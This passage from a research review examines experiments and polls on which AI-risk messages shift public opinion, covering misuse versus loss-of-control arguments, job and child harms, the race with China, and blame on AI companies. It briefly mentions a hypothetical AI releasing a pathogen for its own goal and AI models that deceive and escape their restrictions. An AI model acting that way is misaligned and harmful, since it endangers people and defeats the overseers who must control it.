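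Chance is an unlikely explanation for the first result. If the 28 people who moved had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 80. But Grace and Young did not randomly assign people to versions with and without counterarguments, so other differences between the rounds could have contributed. The format also favoured the critics, who had the last word.

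This round had only about four people per argument, too few to show whether objections weaken misuse arguments more or less than loss-of-control arguments.

### Prior fear and persuasive effect

The polls measure how many people worry about each danger, while the AI Impacts test measures how much an argument changes people's views. Suppose that the share of people worried about misuse rises from 70% to 72% after they read an argument about it, and the share worried about loss of control rises from 50% to 58% after they read an argument about that. Misuse would rank first in a poll taken before or after the reading, even though the loss-of-control argument had four times the effect. An organization that chose its message from the poll would pick the less persuasive argument.

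These figures are invented, and the truth could be the reverse. At the Harvard book talk, people who already knew the arguments changed their estimates least. By that logic, loss-of-control arguments should change people's estimates more than misuse arguments, because fewer people have heard them. The AI Impacts ranking puts misuse arguments higher, though the difference is within its wide margins of error. This may be because people know about AI scams and deepfakes but haven't considered that AI could help someone build a weapon capable of killing most of humanity.

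Clearer Thinking ran a randomized experiment within its survey, but the experiment did not compare the two dangers. A random half of participants read only the one-sentence definitions, and the other half also read a longer description of each problem with examples. Average concern across the 16 problems was 0.14 points higher among those who read the longer descriptions, a difference that Travis M. could not distinguish from zero. He concluded that extra detail does not meaningfully increase concern.

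That conclusion is too strong, because the result is compatible with either no effect or an effect of ordinary size. If people's average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.85, which fits the correlations between the items, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.03 to +0.31. The upper end is about 8% of the scale, similar to what Hoes and Gilardi found for extinction headlines on a five-point scale. The experiment also compared a little information with more of it, so it would not detect any effect of the definitions themselves.

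The longer description of superintelligence shows how hard it is to keep the two dangers apart. It included both a misuse argument, that one person in control of a superintelligence could control the world, and a loss-of-control argument, that perhaps no one could control such a system.

Other studies are relevant but don't answer the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports how different safety arguments affected 111 AI experts, whose reactions may differ a great deal from the public's. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that existential risk came last among the themes tested on 1,063 people, but that theme is broad enough to include both loss of control and misuse.

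A fair comparison would keep the catastrophe constant and vary only its cause. Two groups might read articles of the same length about the same engineered pandemic, with the same death toll. In one article, a terrorist releases the pathogen with a chatbot's help, and in the other, an AI releases it to pursue its own goal. A control group would read neither.

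## Jobs, children and other present harms compared with catastrophe

When Americans choose among warnings about AI, they prefer those about jobs and children to those about extinction. Some campaigners have concluded they should lead with present harms. But their main evidence is a ranking of warnings by preference, which can't show whether either kind changes anyone's mind. In randomized experiments, warnings about present harms change some opinions, but researchers have mostly measured support for policies aimed at the same harm. They don't yet know whether a message about jobs makes people want safety tests for dangerous AI.

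### The ranking of 18 messages

The ranking in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* comes from the campaign agency Blue State, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risk. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find the messages most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

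The organizations wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 MaxDiff questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the theme's result depended little on any one of them. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored modestly well, perhaps because of international news at the time. People were more likely to pick messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling, and existential risk had the lowest average score.

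The mental-health theme scored low mostly because of one message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average score is about zero, meaning that people picked its other two messages as best about as often as worst.

The paper's abstract calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups, and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

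### How MaxDiff scores work

The simplest MaxDiff score for a message is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen best} - \text{times chosen worst}}{\text{times shown}}$$

The score runs from −1, if people pick the message as worst every time they see it, to +1, if they always pick it as best. In this test, 1,063 people answered 15 questions with four messages each, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 per message. If people chose a message as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times, its score would be 710 divided by 3,540, or +0.20. Someone who answered at random would pick any message as best a quarter of the time and as worst equally often, so its expected score would be zero.

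The large number of showings makes the scores precise. If people picked at random, the 95% margin of error for one message would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5}{3{,}540}} \approx 0.023$$

The real margin of error is wider, perhaps twice as wide, because each person saw the same message three or four times and probably reacted similarly each time. Even so, a gap of 0.1 between two messages would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The AI Impacts test was far less precise, which helps explain why campaigners on a limited budget like MaxDiff.

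However, the test measures themes much less precisely than individual messages, because it compares job warnings with extinction warnings using only three examples of each. If the therapist message scored −0.30 and the other two mental-health messages scored zero, the theme would average −0.10. If the organizations had replaced the therapist message with one that scored +0.15, the theme would have averaged +0.05 and might have overtaken one or two others. Three different extinction messages might also have scored better or worse.

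### What last place means

Every MaxDiff question produces one "best" and one "worst", so the scores across all 18 messages average about zero. Some messages must therefore score above zero and others below it, whether all 18 are highly persuasive or none persuades anybody.

The extinction message can rank last and still have a real effect. For example, the jobs message might raise support for an AI law by eight percentage points compared with a control group and the extinction message by five, or the figures might be one point and zero. Both cases could produce the same ranking, but in the first the extinction message is well worth using. Extinction headlines did shift some answers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

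Researchers can partly fix this by anchoring the ranking. After each set of four, they could ask whether any of the messages would make the person act at all, or they could add a dummy message, as AI Impacts did with its argument about music. If the extinction messages scored well above the dummy, that would at least show that people found them better than an irrelevant one.

People may also be poor judges of what would make them act. The organizations also held focus groups, where participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics. They often saw retraining or protecting their position as their own responsibility. People may therefore find the top-ranked theme compelling but deal with it privately, for example by taking a course, rather than contact a representative.

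### Is it the theme or the concreteness?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* attributes the ranking to concreteness, arguing that people respond to harms they can picture happening to themselves or their families, and that extinction is abstract. This is plausible, but the test did not separate concreteness from theme. A message can describe job loss abstractly, as a change in the labor market, or a catastrophe concretely, as a hospital filling up with patients on a particular morning.

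Some evidence suggests that how a danger is described matters separately from which danger it is. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a summary of a 2023 test on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports on short stories that were matched in length and tone and differed only in the feature being tested. The results suggested that vivid stories raise concern about AI, particularly if they show a person affected by the risk. But the therapist message was also a first-person story, and it did poorly. Within the jobs and children themes, messages that stated a risk did better than those that appealed to consensus or told a story. A single sentence may be too short for a story to work.

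The organizations' leading example is the strong public reaction to the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. His death fits both the children and mental health themes, but children ranked second and mental health ranked in the bottom half. The identity of the victim may matter more than the type of harm.

In March 2026, the research group Social Change Lab ran a preregistered randomized trial that measured 3,467 British adults' willingness to act on different AI harms, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI that opposes campaigns against AI, describes a large study by a British group, quite possibly the same one. According to that essay, extinction warnings largely failed, warfare and the environment resonated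 better, and job loss and harm to children motivated people to act.

That would match the American ranking, with the advantage of random assignment. But willingness to act is only what people say they will do. Social Change Lab's funding page on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists the possibility that messages that work in an experiment will fail to mobilize people outside it.

### What happens when workers see AI do their job

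Most warnings about AI and jobs describe what may happen to workers in general. In an unpublished 2025 experiment, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone, Aina Gallego and Piero Stanig instead showed workers videos of a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, performing the most common task in their own occupation.

*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that the videos affected support for policies that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not for classic redistribution from richer to poorer people. The videos presumably raised support for the restrictions. The paper's summary of the result gives no effect sizes, so the experiment is better evidence of which policies' support changed than of how much it changed.

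The pattern makes sense if workers who feel threatened would rather keep their jobs than be compensated for losing them. An automation tax makes replacing workers more expensive. Unemployment benefits help only after they are replaced, and a person who takes pride in a skill may not see benefits as a fair exchange for it.

Less personal warnings also affect worry more than support for compensation. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults in which telling people that automation could come soon made them slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. It didn't meaningfully change their support for retraining programs or a universal basic income. In an experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people read political statements about AI and the economy. A pessimistic statement raised general demand for political intervention by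 6.7 percentage points, but support for regulation and redistribution rose about as much after an optimistic statement as after a pessimistic one. Readers of the pessimistic statement did favor a tax on robots more than readers of the optimistic one.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found the opposite in a British experiment, *Rage Against the Machine?*, in which some of the 1,041 working-age participants used generative AI. Those participants felt no more at risk than the others and came to view the technology more favorably, yet they gave more support to progressive social policy. The results may differ from the video experiment's because people who use AI for a task may see it as a tool rather than the replacement they see when they watch a machine complete their core task. Someone who isn't worried about their own job may still conclude that other people will need help.

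Heinrich and Witko (2025), in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, argue that concern for oneself and concern for society probably both shape attitudes to AI regulation. If so, messages about "your job" and "American jobs" could build support for different laws, and a test that combines the two messages would not detect the difference.

Ordinary surveys can't show how warnings about job loss affect opinion, because people who expect AI to replace them differ from everyone else in other ways. *What is Work For?* (2026), a survey in four countries, found that exposure to AI at work was associated with more demand for redistribution among two of the four types of worker it distinguished. It also found that, in seven of nine major occupation groups, workers who thought AI likely to replace them took a more favorable view of AI's wider impact. A warning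 about job loss is unlikely to make people like AI, so the more likely explanation is that enthusiasts use AI more, think it more capable, and therefore expect it to take over more of their work.

### A warning about electricity

The clearest published measurements for a single present harm concern the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific. They randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of four short texts, each positive or negative and citing either a scientist or a news article.

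The negative text warned that adding AI to every Google search would use 29.2 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, as much as Ireland uses. The positive text explained how AI could cut the energy use of American buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power.

Participants answered on scales from −100 to +100. The table shows differences from the control group, combining the scientist and news versions, which had similar effects.

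| What people rated | Negative text | Positive text |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| AI's effect on humanity | −10.5 | +1.8 (not significant) |
| Own future use of chatbots | −9.3 | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Stricter environmental regulation of AI companies | +5.4 | −4.2 (not significant) |
| Subsidies for AI-run heating and cooling | −6.3 | +15.4 |

The first effect is large, at 15% of the length of the scale. The Georgia State team's general warning about AI moved expectations by 13%. Part of the 15% may be a demand effect, a change in answers caused by people guessing what the researchers want. Brodeur and colleagues also asked readers to rate, on a scale with the same end points, what the text claimed about AI and the environment, which makes the study's purpose fairly obvious. But readers did not simply copy the text, since they rated its message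 below −70 on average, while their own belief fell from about +9 to −21. That is a little over a third of the way to their rating of the message.

Support for regulation moved much less than belief did, by under 3% of the scale, and the result is less certain. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test because they had predicted the direction, and got a P-value of 0.027. The equivalent two-sided 95% interval runs from roughly zero to +11. Most people were already in favor, since the control group averaged +42, but support could still have risen more.

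The positive text was about energy efficiency in buildings, and it strongly raised support for subsidizing AI in building systems. The negative text was about AI in general. It had a smaller effect on support for the same subsidy, and that effect disappears if the analysis leaves out the control variables. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that the positive text had a larger effect because it matched the policy more closely. They didn't ask about any policy unrelated to energy, so the experiment can't show how quickly the effect weakens as the policy becomes less related to the message.

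One result suggests that a warning about a single harm can raise concern about AI as a whole. People who read only about electricity became 10.5 points more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, with an interval of roughly 4 to 17. Their views of AI's effect on their own lives and work also worsened, by nearly six points each, but those results depend on the control variables. Campaigners who hope for this broader effect can take some encouragement, but greater pessimism about humanity does not necessarily mean support for a law.

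### Which harm builds support for which law

Taken together, the experiments cover only a few combinations of harm and policy:

| Experiment | What people saw or did | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anelli and colleagues | Video of AI doing their core task | Automation tax, AI regulation | Classic redistribution |
| UC Merced | Warning that automation may come soon | Worry about jobs, slightly | Retraining, basic income |
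| Haslberger and colleagues | Used generative AI | Progressive social policy | Felt risk to own job |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Text on AI's electricity use | Environmental regulation of AI companies | Preference for a traditional thermostat over an AI one |

The policies on the list would do little about catastrophic risk, with the possible exception of "AI regulation" in the video experiment. That phrase could cover a requirement to test models for dangerous abilities, but a worker who has just watched a machine do their job may well take it to mean limits on replacing employees. No published experiment appears to have shown people a message about jobs or children and then measured support for safety testing specifically.

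In a simple experiment, researchers could randomly assign people to read about job loss, harm to children, extinction or nothing, and then ask everyone whether they support several laws: retraining for displaced workers, age limits on chatbots, tests for dangerous abilities before release, and liability for serious harm. Reliably detecting a five-point rise in support for a law would take about 5,900 people across the four groups. The results would show how each message affects support for each law. If job warnings raised support only for retraining, that would be a serious problem for anyone using them to prevent catastrophe.

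Support for safety rules may already be so high that no message can raise it much. If so, messages about present harms would have to help in some way other than increasing support.

### The case for starting with present harms

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* is mainly about salience, or how important people think an issue is compared with others. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025 and found that they ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Most people favor regulation, but few treat it as a priority. When the public pays little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials are freer to decide it among themselves.

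In the same survey, 57% of people were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. The three organizations therefore propose connecting AI to things people already care about. Politicians who hear from worried parents, workers and patients at once would face what the organizations call "policy demand", and might respond with laws that go beyond any single complaint. Their model is environmental policy, in which separate campaigns on air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into one political cause.

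Their example is chatbot-related suicides. Public anger about these deaths could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, liability for developers, and rules on transparency and whistleblowers. Once a government has auditors and testing rules, it could extend them to catastrophic risks.

They cite Google searches as evidence that this has begun. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk and the international summit at Bletchley Park, then rose when the press covered the suicides in August 2025. The timing is suggestive, but this is a single episode, and people who search for AI regulation don't necessarily support it. The organizations call the data illustrative and note that search patterns are volatile.

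### Laws that may miss the larger danger

The main objection, which *From Catastrophic to Concrete* concedes, is that politicians may pass laws that address only the complaint. Age restrictions, parental controls and content warnings could calm the public without giving regulators any new ability to oversee powerful systems. The companies might also organize against the campaign and dismiss it as a moral panic.

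Even the broader laws on the organizations' list might help less than the organizations hope. A test written in response to a suicide would check how a chatbot talks to a distressed teenager. Checking whether a model can help design a pathogen, or deceive the people supervising it, requires different experts and experiments. The law might also apply only to products the public can use, which would let a company run a far more dangerous model internally without any test. Liability works best when someone can sue and the company can pay after the harm, and neither is likely after a catastrophe.

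On the other hand, setting up an agency is often harder than giving an existing one another task. A regulator with the legal right to inspect models for child safety would already have staff, a budget and access to the companies. But widening its remit later would depend on people still asking legislators to do so, and those who joined a campaign about children might consider the matter settled.

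The match between harm and law matters less in some political fights. In the United States, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has campaigned against federal preemption, a law by Congress that would override state AI laws. ARI's *Coalition petition urges Democratic AI Commission to oppose preemption* reports more than 25,000 petitions, and the group's president, Brad Carson, speaks of safeguards for kids, protections for workers and limits on data centers. A broad override would remove state laws on catastrophic risk along with those on chatbots for children, so people who sign because of their children would be defending both.

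Other campaigners try to connect present harms to catastrophe within a single message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes tests with conservative and liberal focus groups in the summer of 2026. The most successful script began with jobs, data centers and harm to children, moved on to AI models that deceive and escape their restrictions, and then turned to catastrophe. The groups liked that order, but dial tests don't measure whether people drawn in by the present harms would support a law about catastrophe.

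## Arguments about an AI race

Safety campaigners and their opponents both cite the race to build AI, and the opponents' argument may be more persuasive. In one survey, support for limits on AI development fell by 16 percentage points after people answered questions about China. But that survey had no control group, and the only large randomized test of race messages on Americans appears to date from 2018. In most newer polls, more people choose safety rules over staying ahead of China than the reverse.

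### How competition supports opposite conclusions

The claim that everyone is racing to be first in AI can be used to argue for or against slowing down. Supporters of a slowdown might say that competitors are skipping safety checks and should all slow down together, while opponents might say, "If we slow down, China will win."

Both speakers believe there is an AI race, but they disagree about what rivals would do if the United States slowed down and whether a Chinese lead would be worse than a careless American one. A person can therefore favor limits that bind both countries and oppose the same limits if they bind only America. When a poll asks about "limits on AI" without mentioning other countries, respondents have to guess whether the limits would also bind China.

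The second argument has shaped American policy. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how policy circles under President Biden came to believe that artificial general intelligence might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Officials concluded that the United States had to stop China from building it first, and tried to do so mainly by controlling access to chips.

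Researchers have rarely tested the first argument on its own. One of the eleven arguments AI Impacts tested was about competition. It ranked near the bottom, but the ranking was too imprecise to mean much.

### The 2018 arms-race experiment

GovAI, an AI governance research group then based at the University of Oxford, surveyed 2,000 Americans in 2018 and published the results in January 2019. The chapter *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an experiment in which all participants first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning. They also read that the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations, propaganda and military command.

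The control group read nothing more. Three other groups, of about 500 people each, also read a short news article:

- The "pro-nationalist" article argued that America should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, and quoted a senior National Security Council official.
- The "risks of arms race" article warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
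- The "one common humanity" article gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed with two statements. The first was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The second was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China, for example on common safety standards, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

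On average, people weakly agreed with both more military investment and cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so people who wanted more military investment were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation.

Only the Musk article had a detectable effect. The chapter reports that it lowered agreement with military investment by 27%, which most likely means 0.27 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's length. Hoes and Gilardi later found an effect of about the same size for extinction headlines. No article detectably changed support for cooperation with China.

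The Hawking article carried nearly the same warning and had no detectable effect, but this doesn't show that Musk was more persuasive. With groups of this size, the experiment would miss a true effect of 0.15 points about half the time. GovAI also concluded that the Musk article made people more likely to see the two policies as incompatible. The correlation between answers about the two policies was −0.12 among the article's readers and −0.06 in the control group, but chance could easily produce this difference.

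The control group had also read about Chinese spending on AI, so the experiment measured only how much an article added once people had heard about the race. It therefore also doesn't show that the "stay ahead of China" argument fails. GovAI asked about military investment and cooperation, not safety rules, and ran the survey four years before ChatGPT.

### Support for limits before and after questions about China

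The most direct evidence on the "China will win" argument comes from America's New Majority Project's *Rapid Development of AI Technology & the Chinese Threat* (2024). Gingrich360 (the company of former Republican House speaker Newt Gingrich) and the polling firm McLaughlin & Associates surveyed 2,000 registered voters in May 2024. They asked the same question before and after questions about China.

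| Preferred policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Put limits on AI development | 66% | 50% |
| Let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible | 19% | 33% |
| Don't know | 15% | 17% |

In one of the questions in between, respondents read a warning that if America slowed down, China and its ruling Communist Party could take the global lead in AI. Asked which was the greater risk to Americans' safety, 43% chose a Chinese lead in AI and 36% chose rapid AI development at home. In another question, 74% said they had no trust in the party to comply with an international agreement limiting AI.

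Support for limits fell by similar amounts in both parties, 14 points among Democrats and 16 among Republicans, even though they disagreed about the risks. Republicans saw Chinese leadership in AI as a greater risk than rapid development, by 47% to 35%, while Democrats leaned slightly the other way. Age made more difference than party. Support fell from 73% to 52% among baby boomers and older voters, but only from 55% to 53% in Generation Z, where most people saw rapid development as the greater risk.

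Careless answering can't easily explain a shift this large in one direction, so the questions about China probably caused much of it. But the second version of the question began with "Now", which hinted that people might want to reconsider, and some may have given the answer they thought the pollster wanted. The survey also can't separate the effect of fearing Chinese leadership from the effect of being reminded that China might break an agreement. A randomly chosen group that skipped the China questions would have shown how much of the drop those questions caused. About 145 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a 16-point difference.

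Even if the whole drop was real, limits remained more popular than speed by 17 points.

### Choosing between safety and the lead

Other pollsters asked about the trade-off in a single question. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if this meant giving up the lead in AI to China. Republicans were less favorable than Democrats, but more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them.

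Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reports that in March 2025, 65% of voters called preserving America's lead over China a worthwhile goal. It also reports that 62% wanted strict rules to make AI safe and fair even if they slowed innovation, while 20% preferred fewer rules. A politician could truthfully cite either the 65% or the 62% as what the public wants. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll commissioned by the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations. More people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology, but here too someone can hold both views.

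The description of the cautious option matters too. In June 2024, a month after the Gingrich-linked survey, the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates caution on AI, polled 1,040 Americans. According to TIME, 75% in each party preferred "a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. In the question, the careful approach meant preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. National security was thus a reason for caution in this poll but a reason for speed in the Gingrich-linked survey. This could explain much of why support for caution was 75% in this poll and 50% in the other.

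None of these polls measures how much the mention of China changes support, because no comparison group answered the same question without it.

Questions about "giving up the lead" also imply that the United States is ahead in AI, which few Americans believe. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was. A third were unsure. People who think China is already ahead may see little to lose from stricter rules, or they may feel more pressure to catch up. The polls don't show which reaction is more common.

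Estimates of how much Americans care about leading in AI depend on the scale used. In the Pew survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader. *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), from the research organization RAND, calls public support for this goal resounding because 72% rated its importance at 6 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10. But a 6 is just above the midpoint. The same share would be similarly concerned if China led. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but were no more or less worried about China's. RAND infers that the worry comes from attitudes to China rather than to AI. If so, campaigners may not be able to answer the "China will win" argument with facts about the technology.

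### National security as a reason for regulation

Supporters of regulation sometimes also appeal to national security, hoping to win over conservatives. The limited evidence doesn't suggest that this wording helps. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, 2026) describes a survey of 1,007 likely voters that asked about federal oversight in eight ways. National-security testing of the most capable models had the least support, with 59% in favor and 23% opposed, compared with 71% and 13% for mandatory safety testing before release. Even among Republicans, 65% supported the national-security version and 72% the safety version.

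These questions described somewhat different policies, and the institute did not randomly assign people to wordings. Some people may have objected to the federal government doing the testing rather than to the mention of national security. With only about 339 Republicans in the sample, a seven-point gap is also close to what chance could produce.

### Whether mutual limits would restore support

The "China will win" argument would be much weaker if China accepted the same limits. No published study appears to have tested whether a promise of mutual or verified limits restores support among people who turn against safety rules after hearing that argument. People would also have to believe the promise, and three-quarters of voters in the Gingrich-linked survey had no trust that China would comply. In 2018, GovAI asked how likely the US and China were to cooperate on five AI problems. The average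 answers ranged from 40% for preventing surveillance that violates privacy to 48% for making AI systems act on human values.

The closest randomized evidence comes from conjoint experiments, in which people choose between two proposals with randomly assigned features. In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, China and four other countries between June and August 2024. Each proposed AI agreement had between 40 and 160 participating countries, a lead author such as the United Nations or China, one of four levels of enforcement, and a focus such as job losses or autonomous weapons.

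People most strongly preferred agreements with many participating countries. They also preferred some enforcement to none, and the United Nations as lead author. This suggests that a broad, enforced treaty would be more popular than a narrow, voluntary one. But Gallego and colleagues didn't vary whether China was one of the participating countries, or have people first read an argument against slowing down, so the experiment can't show how much of the support lost to such an argument a treaty would recover.

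Americans also seem less drawn to international rules than people in most other countries surveyed. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* reports a December 2025 conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in seven countries. People in five of the countries preferred international to national regulation, Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese participants preferred national rules. The proposals included no information about whether rivals would comply, so an American who chose national rules might still accept a verified agreement with China.

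Fear of China does not necessarily make people reject international bodies. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, analyzed the RAND survey's question about whom people would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI. "None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership, on the scale from 0 to 10, was associated with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above", but had no detectable association with choosing a multinational partnership. These correlations don't show how a message that raised fear of China would affect people's choices.

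The parties differ more on American leadership and working with other countries than on safety testing:

| Survey | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change Research, March 2025 | Preserving the lead over China is worthwhile | 53% | 80% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% |
| Fox News (2026), May | Coordinate AI rules with other countries rather than act independently | about 60% | about 40% |
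| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Coordinate with allies on AI standards | 55% | 49% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Mandatory safety testing before release | 72% | 72% |

The gap between the parties on coordination was about 20 points for "other countries" and only six for "allies", which suggests that the choice of partner matters. But the question format may account for part of the difference, since Fox News asked people to choose between coordinating and acting alone, while the AI Policy Institute asked about a single proposal. Neither question was about a treaty with a rival such as China.

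## Blaming AI companies

The corporate-accountability framing blames companies for AI danger. It draws on the view, held by most Americans in both parties, that tech companies should not make decisions about AI alone. In one pollster's randomized tests, videos that attacked corporations over AI raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether such messages build support for rules to prevent AI catastrophe.

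### The theory behind the framing

Few people know how to hold a machine to account, but blaming a company attributes the danger to people who could have decided differently. It also connects an unfamiliar risk to a familiar complaint, that large firms take the profits while everyone else bears the costs. The remedies are familiar too, since governments already fine, tax and inspect companies. *A Roadmap for Action*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, urges advocates to focus on how that industry works against ordinary people's interests. It argues that political power depends on addressing working people's economic concerns.

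The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, argues in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) that people tend to see technology as objective, so when it does harm they blame whoever used it badly. They then want to control individual wrongdoers and underestimate the need to regulate the industry. The institute recommends saying that a handful of powerful companies control AI. Its toolkit, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), also advises naming the human decisions behind each system, so that people see the system's results as "design choices, not fate."

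FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes three randomized surveys of 7,867 American adults in 2022 and 2023, each with a control group that read nothing. A message linking biased AI to social power improved people's understanding that AI can cause harm. The evidence that talking about power makes people think of regulating the industry is weaker, because it comes from before-and-after interviews without a control group, apparently 50 interviews in August 2024.

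These tests dealt with harm from biased decisions, such as sending more police to Black neighborhoods, and FrameWorks Institute wanted people to worry less about a machine takeover. Some interviewees thought AI might one day take over, and hearing that it isn't conscious seemed to reassure them. The institute counts this as progress, but it would be a setback for campaigners who warn of AI catastrophe. Those campaigners also can't simply reuse the institute's message, because the claim that people control AI at every stage conflicts with the warning that nobody may be able to control it. They could avoid the conflict by accusing companies of recklessness. The owner of a chemical plant is responsible for a leak that nobody intended, and an AI company could likewise be responsible for a system it can't stop.

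### Which companies people distrust

Several surveys by Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, asked about trust. Its *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) reports that in January 2026, 69% of Americans agreed that a few private tech firms shouldn't decide the course of AI on their own, and 17% disagreed. Only 27% trusted tech companies to do the right thing in developing AI.

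That distrust doesn't extend to everything these companies do. In December 2025, 78% had a favorable view of Google, one of the leading AI developers, and 76% had a favorable view of Amazon. Opinion of OpenAI was slightly negative, at 29% favorable and 36% unfavorable, and 79% hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to say. An attack on "Big Tech" therefore included companies that most people liked, and an attack on a specialist AI company could name one that they barely knew. Anthropic has become much better known since then, but not necessarily more trusted. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that a 2026 survey of more than 1,600 people found twice as much trust in the government as in Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe.

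### Populist videos and support for Democrats

Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, published in March 2026, argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat. In the firm's polling, 64% said America is "rigged for the elite" and 26% said it is mostly fair. When asked what the government should prioritize as AI grows, 58% chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if this limits tech companies' profits. 20% chose incentives for companies to outcompete the rest of the world, even if those companies profit while eliminating American jobs. AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more than any other over the past year.

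The presentation ends with results from randomized survey experiments that the firm ran between January 2025 and March 2026. They tested more than 1,000 social-media-style videos and estimated how much each one raised support for Democrats. Videos with what the firm calls "AI-specific populism" raised support more than videos on other topics. These estimates do not cover concern about catastrophe or support for any safety rule.

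It is also hard to tell which part of the videos worked. The sample script predicts mass unemployment and accuses "mega-corporations" of wanting to fire everyone and keep the profits. It then promises anyone who loses a job to AI a new one, with income protected up to $250,000, along with guaranteed health care and housing, all paid for by corporations and billionaires. A viewer who moved toward the Democrats may have responded to the fear, the blame or the promised benefits. Script quality was also not randomized across topics, so the comparison between topics is less reliable than the estimate for any one video.

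The firm's data-center research for the climate coalition America Is All In reports the effects of individual written messages for candidates for governor. The percentiles presumably compare these messages with others the firm has tested.

| Message | Effect on support | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Require human oversight of high-stakes decisions and stop corporations "hiding behind algorithms" | +1.9 points | 95th |
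| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | +1.7 | 92nd |
| Require consent and payment when AI uses artists' work | +1.3 | 69th |
| Make AI companies protect children | +1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and "Big Tech Billionaires" over data centers | +0.6 | 30th |
| Oppose data centers that shift costs onto communities | +0.6 | 28th |

Both the strongest message and the weakest ones blame companies, so blame alone can't explain the ranking. The strongest message makes a specific promise that a human will be accountable for decisions about the reader's health care, job application or legal rights. The most direct attack on billionaires did poorly. Blue Rose Research concludes that abstract appeals to fairness and corruption are less effective, which is somewhat at odds with its praise for populism in the video experiments. Data centers may also be a weaker topic than jobs.

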